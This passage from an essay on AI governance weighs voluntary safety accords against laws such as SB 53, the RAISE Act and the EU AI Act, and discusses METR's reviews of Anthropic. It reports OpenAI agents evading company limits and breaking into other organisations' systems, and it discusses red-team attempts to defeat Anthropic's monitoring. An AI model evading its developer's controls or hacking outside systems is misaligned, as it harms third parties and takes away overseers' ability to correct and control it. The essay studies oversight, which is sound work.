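Now suppose a regulator can demand the safety lead's memo and fine the company $20 million for ignoring a known fault. If the regulator has a one in five chance of finding out, refusing the delay has an expected cost of $4 million, which is more than the delay would cost. The safety lead has no new formal power but is much harder to ignore. If the chance of discovery falls to one in 20, the expected cost falls to $1 million and refusing becomes the cheaper choice again, so even a large fine does little when discovery is unlikely.

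A company also loses less by delaying if its rivals face the same inspections and may have to delay too. Anthropic gave its competitors' behaviour as a reason for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and outside rules that applied to all of them would weaken that excuse.

OpenAI may be an example of a company that could ignore internal warnings with little consequence. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns from within the company months before its agents first broke into other organisations' systems. If so, the company's internal channels got the warnings to people with the authority to act, but those people had too little reason to do so.

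Current arrangements for AI developers differ a good deal in how much it costs a company to ignore them.

| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Who can check | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (signed September 2026) | Safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor the company hires | None |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report the gravest incidents | State officials | $1 million per violation |
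| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | The European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The White House accord

On the same day as the New York Times report, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

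1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

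This is a sensible structure. If OpenAI had had a working second layer, someone outside the on-call team might have asked why the tests were still running after the alert of 27 June. The fourth layer gives the directors a source of information that doesn't depend entirely on managers, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023.

But the chain of reports ends inside the company. In Bovens's terms, the accord makes employees and managers answer to directors, but doesn't make the company answer to anyone who could punish it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. The accord does mention that laws or regulations might eventually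 make sense. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced some after its AI task force met with the companies. The list of companies in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names SpaceX where the September reports named xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

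As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline with an auditor who had signed a contract but not yet reviewed anything. A company that missed the deadline would face bad publicity and perhaps an angry president, which matters to companies that want government contracts and favourable policy. But this consequence is unpredictable, because it depends on whether the president cares more about the missed deadline than about the company's next data centre. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor could be sued for deceiving the public, but under ordinary consumer law, not the accord.

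### California and New York

California's SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework enforceable in court. Most of its duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a very high computing threshold. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they can be fined if they don't follow it. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

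SB 53 goes much further than a voluntary code, but because the state can penalise a company for breaking a specific promise, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep promises vague. Stelling and colleagues found many frameworks full of phrases such as "may consider" before most of the law's duties took effect. A developer that promises only to consider a pause faces little risk of a penalty. The law also lets a company weaken its framework, provided it says so and gives a reason.

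The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is less than an hour's revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a state lawsuit would bring its own costs, but the fine alone would not persuade a manager to give up a profitable launch.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to update anyone who uses it on their report. These rules address some of the fears that ethics workers described to Ali and colleagues. However, the law doesn't list outside evaluators as protected recipients, so it doesn't clearly cover the kind of disclosure at issue when OpenAI dismissed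 three employees over information they had allegedly shared with evaluators.

The law's reporting thresholds are its most obvious weakness. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. The definition covers four things:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
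- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

As far as is publicly known, the break-in at Hugging Face fit none of these categories, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest, because the agents had evaded OpenAI's limits, but a prosecutor would have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. Legislators apparently wanted to spare officials from trivial reports, but they set the thresholds so high that near misses, from which regulators in other industries learn most, could go unreported.

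New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53, but it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office could matter more than the size of the fines, since Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that companies keep their promises when someone monitors them regularly.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU has combined a voluntary code of practice with a law that applies whether or not a company signs the code. The AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable models. The code, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains in detail how to meet these duties.

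Signing the code makes compliance easier to prove. The Commission says it will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code, and it can count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the law, and can expect more requests for information. Most leading developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

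Meta did sign the White House accord. The two documents differ in so many ways that this proves little about Meta's motives, but critics of self-governance would expect it, since the accord places a lighter burden on signatories and carries no penalty for breaking it.

The safety chapter goes further than California's rules. Under it, developers of the most capable models should normally let independent outsiders evaluate those models, unless they are similar to ones already shown to be safe. Developers should also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Hugging Face attack fits this description much better than any of California's four, but it is less clear how the reporting duty applies to an unreleased experimental model.

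A reporting rule couldn't have prevented the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, well inside any deadline, but nobody had acted on what staff knew in June. To catch such a failure, a regulator would have to examine how a company handles alerts before one leads to a reportable incident.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. For the developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. Companies probably worry more about having a model withdrawn, because they could lose everything it would have earned in Europe.

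These powers are only four months old. A company has the right to answer the Commission's findings before it pays a fine, and a contested case would normally take much longer than that, so it is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will use them. The Act's rules for high-risk systems also show how far EU deadlines can slip.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside audit is the part of the accord most likely to change what companies do, because the auditors don't report to the managers they are judging. METR, which examined OpenAI's agents in July, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

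*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers saw only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

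They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their conclusion is much less reassuring than the low risk estimate suggests, because Anthropic is working to remove the limitations that it mainly rests on.

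The public could not check an important part of the reasoning. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that appeared only in the internal version. According to a security-focused blog post about the report (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic left details of some weaknesses out of the public version so that they wouldn't turn up in search results or in training data for future models. This precaution is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust the reviewers' judgement about how serious the weaknesses are.

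METR's work has had some effect without any legal power behind it. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company then fixed. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the company's February report on the danger that AI might automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. In May, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines METR had set out in an updated review. Supporters of self-governance can fairly cite this as a case of a company inviting criticism and responding to it.

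In October Anthropic agreed to give METR much better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it will show that material to outsiders, who will publish their conclusions. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models work. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

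METR's high-access assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, shows what the public gains and loses from such an arrangement. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

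METR therefore had access to more information than in its October review, but readers could see less of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR could at least list the important evidence it had to leave out. It also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more troublesome because other experts might have interpreted it differently. If Anthropic disagreed with METR about whether its models had crossed the early warning threshold, METR could not make the company act as if they had.

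*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't. Amodei had compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place in large banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and are backed by its powers, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies.

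Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, which answer the worry about vetoes but not the worry that Anthropic could remove its evaluators. Gyges also goes too far in treating these weaknesses as if they made METR's work nearly worthless, since METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The objection about power is stronger, because Anthropic would break no law by choosing different evaluators next year, whereas a bank can't replace its supervisor with a friendlier one.

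### What enforcement could make worse

Supporters of self-governance have three serious replies. The first is that rules lag behind the technology. Legislators wrote SB 53 with deaths, stolen models and billion-dollar disasters in mind, and did not anticipate the incident that happened ten months after the governor signed it. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote a new rule for severe alerts within weeks. Enforcing outdated precautions could even do harm if engineers spent their time documenting compliance with chatbot rules instead of monitoring agents. This is a good argument for broad legal duties with technical details that officials can update, which is roughly what the EU has tried to write, but it is a weaker argument against having an enforcer at all.

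Companies may also disclose less if disclosure brings a penalty. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi picks out several embarrassing admissions from Anthropic's August report, including that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that unrestricted agents had operated unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI's report included the alert of 27 June. A cautious lawyer who expected a fine for each admission would probably have cut these disclosures from both reports.

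Short and Toffel's results give this objection some support, since factories that committed themselves under explicit threat were less likely to follow through. But the scheme they studied suggests a remedy, punishing a company less for a fault it reports than for one it hides. American aviation has done something similar since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to NASA's confidential system can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could treat near misses the same way and keep its fines for concealment, ignoring known dangers and refusing to answer.

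The third reply is that companies can capture the outside auditors they pay, and there is unusually good evidence for this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

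The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. It does show that capture is a serious danger and that a regulator can reduce it. This danger is at least as strong an objection to the accord as to legal enforcement, because the accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Li and colleagues found that third-party certification had no significant effect on accidents under Responsible Care, which is another reason not to expect much from an auditor just because it comes from outside the company.

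### What the first audits would have to show

The six companies' accord will soon test whether outside audits can work without an outside enforcer. The first reports would be useful only if they covered what employees and managers did, as well as what the models did. METR's terms at OpenAI excluded the company's own decisions. An auditor under the accord should be able to pick a sample of serious alerts from the past year and find out who saw each one, what they advised and who decided to carry on.

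A clean audit report would be hard to interpret, because the system might have no faults or the auditor might have missed them. Companies could reduce this doubt by having a few trusted security staff plant known faults before the audit, such as a monitor switched off during a harmless test. If the auditor found only two of ten planted faults, its failure to find any real ones would be weak evidence that none existed.

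The most informative evidence would be how companies responded to findings that were expensive to fix. Suppose the six audits produced 20 findings each, and a law already required companies to correct half of the 120. If companies fixed 80 percent of the problems in both groups at about the same speed, supporters could claim that an audit is enough. If they fixed 80 percent of the problems covered by law and 40 percent of the others, the law would probably be responsible for many of the corrections. Researchers would have to compare findings of similar cost and seriousness, and allow for the possibility that one careless company could account for many of the failures.

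Even the result that favours supporters would need careful reading, because the companies will be on their best behaviour in the first year, while state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, the Commission's new powers are in force and the accord contains hints of later laws. The second and third audits would be better evidence, especially at a company that had fallen behind its competitors and had a finished model waiting for release.

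Readers would also need to know what happened when an auditor and a company disagreed. Each report could list the auditor's recommendations, the company's response and the date by which the company promised to act. It could also note anything the company redacted and whether the auditor objected. The accord's board committees are supposed to complete their first compliance review by the end of January, possibly before any auditor has finished. They could begin by publishing the questions they want the auditors to answer.
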